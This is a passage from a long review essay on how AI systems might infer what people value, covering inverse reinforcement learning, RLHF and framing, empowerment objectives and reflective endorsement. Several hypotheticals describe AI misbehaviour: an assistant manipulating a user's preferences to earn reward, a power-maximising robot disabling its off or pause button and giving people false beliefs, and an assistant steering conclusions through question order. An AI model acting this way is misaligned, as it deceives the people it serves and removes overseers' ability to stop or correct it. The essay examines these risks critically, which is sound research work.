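People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Such beliefs cannot come from observing behaviour alone.

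Shah and colleagues propose some assumptions that an AI could use. If we assume that Alice comes close to getting what she wants, we can discard the two explanations in which she takes the smaller result. We might also assume that she decides in the same way in similar situations, and that we know what she wants in some of them. For example, if she takes $10 over $5 wherever we put the notes, she is neither indifferent nor perverse about money, so presumably she isn't about lunch either. To rule out the "rational" explanation, we need to assume that her rewards depend on the meal and not on where she was standing when she chose it.

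Knowing the generator of the biases would supply part of the missing information. If we knew that Alice divides each option's value by 1 plus the wait and chooses the option with the larger result, we could infer from her decision to set out for the café that it is worth more than 4/3 of a doughnut to her, and from her decision at the door that it is worth less than two.

But researchers have to establish the generator first, usually by assuming that they know what people want. Prospect theory's curves, for example, come from experiments in which psychologists assumed that participants wanted more money. That assumption is reasonable, but the curves may not apply to friendship or health. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

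A generator also has to distinguish mistakes from tastes. Someone who turns down a slightly favourable gamble may dislike risk, or she may be judging the amounts imprecisely. An AI should protect her from risk if she dislikes it, and correct her if she is misjudging the amounts. Her choices between gambles might look the same in both cases. The best evidence for imprecision came from people's judgements of number rather than their choices between gambles.

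Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the decision process, and illustrate the idea with a poker game between a different Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand and stays in, although Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

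If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still need to know what the program's variables stood for, and working this out for a human brain would be much harder. In practice we would watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards, but interpreting that would also require normative assumptions.

Resource-rational analysis could also supply assumptions, because it derives people's biases from their goals and limitations. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

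### Building known biases into the model

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that models many possible people, each with her own tastes, beliefs, discount rate and tendency to make random errors. Only some foresee that they will give in to temptation. The program starts by treating all these people as equally likely, then gives more weight to those who would probably have taken the observed route.

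In one of their examples, Beth has tastes like Alice's but knows she would give in to temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The program also allows for other reasons for the detour. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, Beth may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

In one test, the program's data were three lunch trips by the same person. She ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, but the program calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought she preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that most people reason like the program.

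Their other experiments support it better. One group of 120 people knew that the person had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the most plausible explanation of her route. People without that background more often suggested mistaken beliefs or a liking for a particular shop. The program's three most likely explanations matched theirs.

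Agreement with human judges is a sensible test, but it uses people's shared normative assumptions as the standard of correctness. Evans and colleagues say finding alternatives to this standard is a priority. The program is also limited to the biases its designers included. If Alice went into the shop because she met a friend at the door, the program would have to attribute her visit to temptation, taste, false belief or chance.

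A bias can even make a person's wants easier to infer, if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a choice in which a rational person would avoid a hole whatever rewards lay near it, so her behaviour would not show which reward she valued more. An optimist would reveal this by risking a fall to reach the one she preferred.

### Learning the biases from data

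Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans instead of specifying it. They simulated twelve kinds of decision-maker moving around a grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some were overconfident, some short-sighted and some inconsistent over time, and half of the twelve also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They scored each method by how much true reward an ideal planner would earn if it relied on the inferred rewards:

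| What the method assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker is optimal | 67% |
| The decision-maker is optimal apart from random errors | 80% |
| Nothing specific about biases, but rewards are known in some tasks | 90% |
| Nothing specific about biases, but planning is close to optimal | 86% |
| Nothing specific about biases, and no known rewards or near-optimal planning | 3% |

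The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. For an optimal decision-maker, the method with no such assumptions predicted 72% of moves correctly in new grids, compared with 64% for the method that started from near-optimal planning. But the more accurate method had inferred almost useless rewards, so an AI company that chose between such systems by how well they predicted people would choose the wrong one.

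Shah and colleagues were disappointed with learning how a subject plans, because their neural network planned imprecisely. When the subject was optimal, they recovered 98% of the reward with an exact planner and about 87% with a learned one. But using the exact planner meant assuming that the subject was optimal, which was true in that case. Over all twelve kinds of simulated subject, the exact planner averaged only 72%, because it failed badly with some that made random errors. Learning therefore looks more useful than their summary suggests, though they tested it only on simulated people whose planning was much simpler than a human's.

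### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

Any model of human decisions will contain errors, so it matters whether small ones are harmless. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures a model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability. If a person turns left 80% of the time and the model says 70%, the divergence is about 0.026.

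Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the learner's model, but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. They construct this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions the learner observed. They reasonably think real people are unlikely to be like this.

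Their second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence

where *c* is larger when a small change in the reward makes a big difference to how well it explains the behaviour. A better model therefore gives a better guarantee. Because the error is squared, halving the limit on its typical size takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

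The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that when an outcome becomes steadily more attractive, an action that has become less likely does not become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem that violates it, and a person like Beth can violate it too. Suppose that the café is worth 10 to her, that the short route takes her past the doughnut shop after two minutes and to the café after three, and that a detour gets her to the café in four:

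- If a doughnut is worth 4, she takes the short route, because she knows she will walk past the shop.
- If it is worth 5.5, she knows she would go in. The doughnut counts for 5.5/3 = 1.83 and the café by the detour for 10/5 = 2, so she takes the detour.
- If it is worth 7, the doughnut counts for 7/3 = 2.33, so she takes the short route again.

A learner that saw only her first steps along the short route could not tell whether she cared about doughnuts a little or a lot. The guarantee may therefore fail for people who plan around their own weaknesses, which is fairly common. Some people, for example, avoid keeping biscuits in the house.

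Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in a computer game in which players land a spacecraft. They trained a program to imitate the combined play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As they brought the learner's model of the players closer to this imitation, the learner's estimate of what the players wanted steadily improved. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

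Both theorems also assume that, with the right model of the person, only one reward fits her behaviour best. This excludes the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In 2024 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the question without this assumption and concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. It is therefore still unclear whether ordinary human biases are harmless enough for the optimistic theorem to apply.

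### From observed values to unobserved ones

Even perfect inference from behaviour would miss most of what people care about, because they never get the chance to act on it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want one either. He can infer this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

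He argues that values have a generative structure, in which people want many things because they expect them to lead to other things. The value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

where *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Each impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of something else. For example, suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, being vaccinated has a value of 5.

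A utility function would record the 5 and the −100 but not the connection between them. If Miriam learned that this year's vaccine did not work, someone who knew the connection could predict that the value she places on getting it would fall to −1. De Font-Reaulx adds that inverse reinforcement learning may misclassify an instrumental value as a reward, which would wrongly imply that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated.

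Statistics can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify recommends bands a listener has never heard. De Font-Reaulx thinks this will fail for unprecedented events, such as new kinds of catastrophe. His own method should work well in those cases, because a catastrophe would damage many things we already know people want.

It is less convincing as an answer to the complexity-of-value thesis, which he calls false. The formula still needs an *r* for everything people value for its own sake, and Yudkowsky claimed that there are many such things. If a new technology made people safer but less free, an AI could not predict whether they would approve of it without knowing how they weigh these two basic values against each other. People's judgements about such trade-offs are also the most sensitive to changes in wording.

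The structure may change with experience too. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that cover situations in which people were previously rewarded, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. Someone who took up running for her health might then keep running after her doctor told her it was damaging her knees. An AI that assumed she still ran only for her health would wrongly expect her to stop.

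De Font-Reaulx supports his proposal with examples and with neuroscience on how people estimate value, but he does not test it on an AI. A language model might already be able to make such inferences, because its training text contains many explanations of why people want things. That text could also supply normative assumptions about when people are making mistakes.

### Whether language models infer the deeper value

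*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models infer the value behind a person's choices. In one example, a patient chooses doctors because they take time to explain treatments, but all of them happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that understood her reason would recommend other doctors who explain treatments well, while one that learned the surface pattern would recommend more family doctors.

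The benchmark first links a value to a superficial feature and then separates them. A model might read about a user who always prefers an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. It then predicts whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm and writes informally or one that promotes justice and writes formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

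Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30, so they followed the superficial feature 70% of the time. Every model scored below 0.5, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The average rose only to 0.33 with instructions to go by the deeper value, and fell to 0.25 with instructions to reason step by step. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

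In the examples, the value and the feature predict the user's choices equally well, so an observer needs a normative assumption to decide which one matters. The low scores therefore do not prove that the models were wrong about her. The equal fit also explains why the score was almost the same after 5 examples (0.31) as after 40 (0.30). Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect correlation is a worst case, and that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable.

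The result with explicit instructions is better evidence of a weakness, because the instructions specified what kind of pattern to look for. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have difficulty working out the value from the examples. People who knew which value a user preferred predicted her choice correctly in 91% of trials, but this was an easier task, and the paper's main results include no human score on the benchmark itself. The nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the much more capable models released since then may do better.

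An assistant that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on examples like these. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the user caring about the value and 0.7 to her caring about the style, and expects her to follow whichever she cares about 90% of the time. It then offers her a choice between one option that fits only the value and another that fits only the style. If she chooses the first, the odds that she cares about the value rise ninefold, from 3:7 to 27:7, which is a probability of 79%.

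## What to specify for an AI: choices, generators or considered judgements

Even if an AI could predict everything a person would choose, feel and say on reflection, its developers would still have to decide what it should aim for. They could have it follow people's choices, build into it the mechanism that produces human values, have it give people more options, or have it follow the judgements people reach after thinking. Before comparing these targets, it helps to ask whether a value's origin affects how much reason we have to act on it.

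### Whether a value's origin gives it authority

Natural selection favours traits that help genes spread, but few people make spreading their genes their own goal, as the use of contraception shows. A mother who learns that parental love evolved because it helped genes spread does not decide to love her adopted son less, because knowing why people love children gives her no reason to care about genes instead. If developers built an AI to promote the spread of genes because our values evolved to do so, it would pursue a goal that almost nobody shares.

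The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolved origins do threaten the authority of values, if we think of that authority in a certain way. Her target is realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, because ancestors who cared about such things as their children's survival left more descendants.
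2. If selection had no connection with the truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched that truth.
3. A realist could say that our ancestors survived because they could detect what was valuable. But there is a simpler explanation. Parents who value their children feed them, and this spreads their genes whether or not children are valuable.
4. Realists therefore have little reason to trust their own values.

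Charles Darwin had made a similar point in 1871. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

David Enoch replied in 2010 that the match between our values and what is good need not be a coincidence. If survival is generally good, then selection pushed our ancestors' values towards what is good by making them value things that helped them survive, even though nobody detected any truths. But selection would lead us to believe that survival is good whether or not it was true. A realist can therefore hold a consistent position, but Enoch's reply would not persuade someone who already doubted her values.

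Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep our values. If things are valuable because people value them, the fact that our values evolved doesn't undermine them. Neither she nor Enoch gives any independent authority to the aim of the mechanism that produced our values.

A value's origin can still matter to the person who holds it. A woman who distrusts her brother because of a story her aunt told her may stop when she learns the story was a lie. She may also reject a taste she got from an advertisement and keep one she got from her grandmother. In each case she judges the value's history by her own standards, and an AI would have to know those standards to respect her values.

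### Training on choices

Suppose Nora's father can no longer live alone, and she asks an AI assistant to help her arrange his care. A leaflet says that out of 100 people like him, 90 avoid a serious fall during a year in a care home, and 80 avoid one during a year living with family. Nora decides that he should move in with her. If the leaflet had said that 10 have a serious fall in a care home and 20 have one living with family, she would have chosen the care home. On reflection, she would agree that both versions give the same information.

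An assistant that followed her expressed choice would do whatever the leaflet led her to pick. Training on many people's choices does not remove the problem. As Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) explain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, the most popular way to align language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences as a score for each response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In the usual version,

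score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that a worker prefers A to B.

Suppose 70% of workers prefer the response that recommends home care after reading about falls avoided, but only 30% do after reading about falls suffered. If half the comparisons use each wording, the share preferring home care, *p*, is 50% and both responses get the same score, as if people were indifferent. If four-fifths of the comparisons mention falls avoided, *p* is 62% and home care scores 0.49 higher. This difference comes from the developers' choice of wording, but the reward model records it as a preference for home care.

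The effect could be worse when the language model chooses the wording. If people approve of responses that recommend home care and describe its risks as falls avoided, training will reinforce both the recommendation and the description. The model can then gain approval through framing, without giving better advice. The formula also scores each response independently of the others, so it cannot represent a decoy effect. If workers ranked three responses at once and the worst made one of the others look better, the reward model would score that response too highly.

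Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), call the wider approach "preferentist" and describe it as four theses: people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, doing so is rational, an AI serving one person should match her preferences, and an AI serving many people should combine their preferences. They object to treating preferences as basic. If Nora prefers home care because of her ideas about loyalty and independence, a score for home care leaves those ideas out, and she may have no common scale for weighing them.

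They would instead have an AI follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. This helps with Nora's leaflet, since a good adviser would show her both sets of figures whatever she prefers. It helps less with her decision, because a standard for advisers does not determine how much risk of falling is worth accepting for her family's company.

Preferentist assumptions are common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that 87% of the 94 papers it reviewed used some form of utility maximisation. It also reports that 53% treated values as static, but this figure is much less reliable because the reviewers agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

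Training an AI on people's choices works if those choices come from a stable ranking plus errors that cancel out. If the choices also depend on how the question is asked, as the experiments on framing and pricing suggest, collecting more of them only measures the question's influence more precisely.

### When the AI changes what people want

An assistant that talks to Nora every day may also change her preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this is unavoidable, because people form their preferences partly by interacting with the systems meant to satisfy them. They divide preferences into four layers. Nora may want a full night's sleep (a short-term want), need to keep her job (a goal), see herself as someone who looks after her family (an identity), and believe in kindness (a value). A system that tracks only what she clicks on will mostly learn about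 her short-term wants.

In most models of learning from people, the reward function is fixed and the AI's actions change only the world. In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's preferences and beliefs can also change at every step. These changes depend on what the AI does and how it presents information. Kanwal and Tran treat presentation separately because designers control much of it.

Suppose the assistant can find satisfactory home care for 60% of families and a satisfactory care home for 90%. Nora wants home care. If its developers reward the assistant when she is satisfied at the end of the year, it has a 60% chance of earning the reward by doing what she asked, and a 90% chance if it first persuades her to want a care home. She would be sincerely pleased with the result, so a survey would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

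Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI may pursue a person's well-being. For instance, it should not create too much conflict between her layers of preference, and she should still endorse what happened when she looks back at the end. The second limit alone would not protect Nora, since she looks back with the preferences the assistant gave her. They therefore add limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. These are sensible aims, but somebody has to decide how much influence is too much, and the paper includes no experiment testing whether a system could measure it.

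In earlier work, Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that an AI following this rule would often do nothing. If Nora might come to prefer either a care home or home care, the assistant could arrange neither.

Technology already influences people, though not always by much. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing the emotional content of their news feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their posts, by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They also used Facebook less after the study ended, which suggests that using it had created part of their earlier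 demand for it. Neither study involved an assistant that could converse with people and remember them, so the effects of AI could be considerably larger.

### Copying the mechanism

Developers could instead try to give an AI the mechanism that produces human values. Steven Byrnes, whose theory of social drives traces compassion to innate circuits in the brain, has discussed building AI systems with human-like social instincts. Such a system would find people's happiness rewarding and learn from that, as children do, so it would not need a list of values. Developers might also be able to leave out drives such as envy. If this worked, the system might be kind in ways that people would recognise, even in situations nobody had foreseen.

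But the two children in the swimming example had the same innate rewards and still came to value different things, because one bad day kept Ben out of the water. Copies of an AI could diverge in the same way. An AI would also have different experiences from any human. It might talk to thousands of families in a day, have no childhood or body, and never grow old. Even people with similar genes and upbringings disagree about whether to look after their parents at home.

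The method would also give the AI values of its own. People want status, company and control of their own lives, and an AI with the same drives might not put Nora's wishes first. It could also have human biases. If framing effects come from the same mechanism as compassion, an AI with a faithful copy of that mechanism would recommend home care after reading one leaflet and a care home after reading the other.

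Copying the generator therefore assumes that researchers can identify it accurately, and that its output depends more on the innate rewards than on later experience. If they leave out a reward, the system may lack everything people learn from it. If experience matters more, they would also have to reproduce a suitable upbringing, and nobody knows which parts of a human upbringing are essential.

### Giving people more options

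Jacob Cannell hopes to avoid this difficulty. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values, because it can empower people and leave them to pursue their own goals. He also thinks such an AI would be technically close to a selfish one, because any capable AI will need to represent itself and others, and a selfish AI would calculate its own future influence much as a helpful AI would calculate ours.

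Cannell's argument requires only that having more options usually helps people achieve their goals, even if empowerment did not generate human values. One risk, which Cannell acknowledges, is that helpful and selfish systems would both begin by gaining knowledge and resources for themselves, so it could be very hard to tell them apart from what they say or do.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea in games by giving an assistant the aim of increasing the number of states another player could reach. The assistant learned to open a door for the player and, if it planned far enough ahead, to get out of the way. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel that led to the player's reward, because the player would have fewer options inside.

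In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a method for more complicated games. Their assistant learns to predict later states of the game with and without information about what the person has just done. If the information greatly improves the prediction, the action had a large influence, and the assistant gets a large reward. The reward measures the influence people actually exert rather than the most they could exert, so it is easier to calculate.

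They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The other cook was a program trained to imitate people. The table gives the average score in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferring the cook's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
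| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored 21% to 40% more than random moves. It also beat the method that tried to infer the cook's reward, but that is a weak comparison, because random moves did about as well as that method in one kitchen and much better in another. The experiments included no real people.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people obtain. The average is taken over rewards spread evenly across every possible state of the world, so it gives as much weight to wanting a parent to fall as to wanting him to stay on his feet. Nora's wishes are far from a random sample of these rewards, so the theorem does not show that empowering her would help her get what she wants.

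### Power over many possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by how reliably a person could achieve each of many possible goals. Their formula is

power = log₂ (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + *v*₃² + …)

where each *v* is the probability that she would achieve one of the goals if she had it. They allow other exponents, but use 2 in their experiment. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, which between them lead to four outcomes with a probability of one half each, has log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours reliable options.

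The formula also takes account of people's mistakes. As a menu gets longer, a person is more likely to pick something she did not intend. With an exponent of 2, the best number of options is about

*e*^β − 1

where β measures how accurately she chooses. If β is 2, this is 6.4. An assistant using the formula would show Nora about six care arrangements, whereas one that maximised the number of options would show her every arrangement it could find.

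In the experiment, a simulated robot shared a grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. This is encouraging, but the grid was tiny and contained only one person.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their robot would do in other situations, and some of the results are less attractive. If it made everyone more able to achieve their goals, the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, and sometimes one that would pause it, because people have less power without its help. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that all of these effects are undesirable, and they call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach.

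### When people want fewer options

The usual objection to empowerment is that a person may reasonably want fewer options. An AI that only maximised her options would discourage her from spending her savings. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then take fewer kinds of holiday. Few people would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

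Nora faces a similar choice. Suppose she could spend her free time in 16 different ways if her father went into a care home and in four if he lived with her. That is 4 bits against 2, so an assistant designed to empower her would recommend the care home. The wording of the leaflet would not affect the recommendation, which is an improvement. But the assistant would treat looking after him as a loss of power, when it may be the main thing she wants her freedom for.

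The assistant also has to decide whom to empower. Suppose Nora's father would have 1 bit of power in the care home and 2 bits in her house. The care home gives the family 5 bits in total, and home care gives them 4. Heitzig and Potham do not add up the bits, because they want to discourage an AI from concentrating power in a few people. In a simple version of their method, a person with *w* bits counts for −2^(−*w*). Then

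care home: −2^(−4) − 2^(−1) = −0.56

home care: −2^(−2) − 2^(−2) = −0.50

and home care is better. The recommendation depends on how much equality matters, which is a moral judgement that the definition of power cannot supply.

An AI that increased people's power might also try to change them. Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone from one that spends Monday making her want power more. Both would leave her with more resources from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that a very capable AI could earn the money more easily than it could brainwash her, and suggested that developers use learned human values for short-term matters. The first answer depends on which method is easier. The second is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of learning values, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

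Empowerment, or giving people more options, is a good target for an AI if the mechanisms behind human values mostly produce goals that are easier to reach with more options. Where they produce promises, loyalty and love for particular people, an AI that maximises options may protect people's freedom while making it harder for them to do what they want with it.

### Working out what a person would endorse

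Nora's considered judgement about her father may be better than her response to a leaflet. Yudkowsky similarly proposed that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. He called this our coherent extrapolated volition and limited it to wishes that converge as we reflect.

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, set out a more detailed procedure in 2019. It starts with partial preferences, which are judgements that one imagined situation is better than another that differs in some respect. Nora might imagine her father waking up alone in a strange room and think this worse than his waking up in her house. Her judgement comes from her own picture of the world, so it supplies some of the information missing from her behaviour. The procedure then weights her partial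 preferences and combines them into a utility function, adjusting for her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences.

Suppose the company of his family gives home care 5 points, Nora's wish to avoid guilt adds 3, and keeping her job gives the care home 6. Home care wins by 8 to 6. If Nora also thinks that guilt should not influence the decision, home care loses by 5 to 6. Another of her meta-preferences, that wording should not matter, removes the framing effect. The procedure is attractive in this respect because it uses Nora's own standards to separate her values from her biases. But people's meta-preferences are often vague or contradictory, and Armstrong, who aims for an adequate result rather than a perfect one, has to use default rules where meta-preferences do not settle how to combine the other preferences.

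Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, described in 2023 how reflection can also simplify values. In value systematisation, an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a broader one. Nora might realise that she visits her father on Sundays, cooks his favourite meals and wants him out of a care home all because she cares about his happiness. She would then accept a care home if he would be happier there.

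More than one broader value may fit the same narrower values. Nora could equally conclude that she has been respecting her father's wishes. Both principles support Sunday visits, but they conflict if he insists on living alone and is miserable. She could go further and decide that everyone's happiness matters equally, and then she might give the money for his care to strangers who need it more. Each step shortens the description of her values and removes some of her original reasons for caring. Ngo thinks an AI could acquire dangerous goals in the same way, by replacing the values its developers intended with a simpler one that covers most of them.

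### Asking people what they value

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect considered judgements directly. They define values as what people pay attention to when choosing because it matters in itself, not only as a means to something else. In their study, 500 people, representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a boy who refused to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

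The study had three stages:

1. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised their value on a card, which they could edit.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser.
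3. The researchers linked two values when a majority agreed that one was wiser in a particular context, and ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. If one person judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, both judgements count in favour of D.

The process took a typical participant 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 links. Ninety-seven percent of participants completed a card, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position. Women who had considered an abortion expressed the value "informed autonomy" most often. This value rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts.

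Participants endorsed values from the other questions about as often as values from their own (38.3% versus 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were vague enough to suit almost any question.

GPT-4's stories are a more serious weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that this needs more research, because the storytelling may partly explain why participants agreed. All the participants were American. The study also did not train a model on the results, so it could not show whether people would prefer the behaviour of such a model.

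A card for Nora might include an instruction to look for arrangements in which her father still feels at home. This instruction would improve the assistant's advice, and it does not depend on how the leaflet describes falls. But it would not specify how many extra falls to accept for such an arrangement. Nora had no settled answer to that question, which is why her choice changed with the leaflet.

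### When the order of reflection matters

Reflection can also lead to different conclusions depending on where a person starts. Suppose Nora considers a third arrangement, in which a carer lives with her father in his own house, and ranks the three in these ways:

| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nora's house | Care home | Live-in carer |
| Nora's freedom | Care home | Live-in carer | Nora's house |
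| Her father's wishes | Live-in carer | Nora's house | Care home |

She compares two arrangements at a time and prefers whichever is better on two of the three considerations. If she starts with her house and the care home, her house wins on cost and her father's wishes. She then compares her house with the live-in carer, which is better for her freedom and her father's wishes, so she hires the carer. If she starts with the care home and the carer, the care home wins, and then loses to her house. If she starts with her house and the carer, the carer wins, and then loses to the care home. In each case she chooses the arrangement she left until last.

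Each time, Nora has reasoned sensibly and considered every arrangement, so she might sincerely endorse the result. An assistant that chose the order of her questions could therefore choose her conclusion without telling her anything false. Real people are susceptible too, since the order in which professional philosophers read trolley problems affected the principles they endorsed afterwards.

People who know how much each consideration matters can avoid this circle by adding up the weights instead of counting wins. But that would bring back the trade-offs that people find hardest to make consistently. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small circle in their participants' judgements and left it out of the ranking. However, participants judged only the changes of value that GPT-4 had proposed, so other circles may have gone unnoticed.

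Relying on considered judgements therefore assumes that the process behind them reaches similar conclusions from different starting points. If it does not, an AI could work through the decision in several orders and act only on the conclusions it reaches in all of them, much as Bernheim and Rangel rank options only when the ranking holds under every framing. In Nora's case, the assistant might reject leaving her father to live alone whatever the order, but reach different conclusions about the other three arrangements. It would then have to show her those differences and leave the choice to her.
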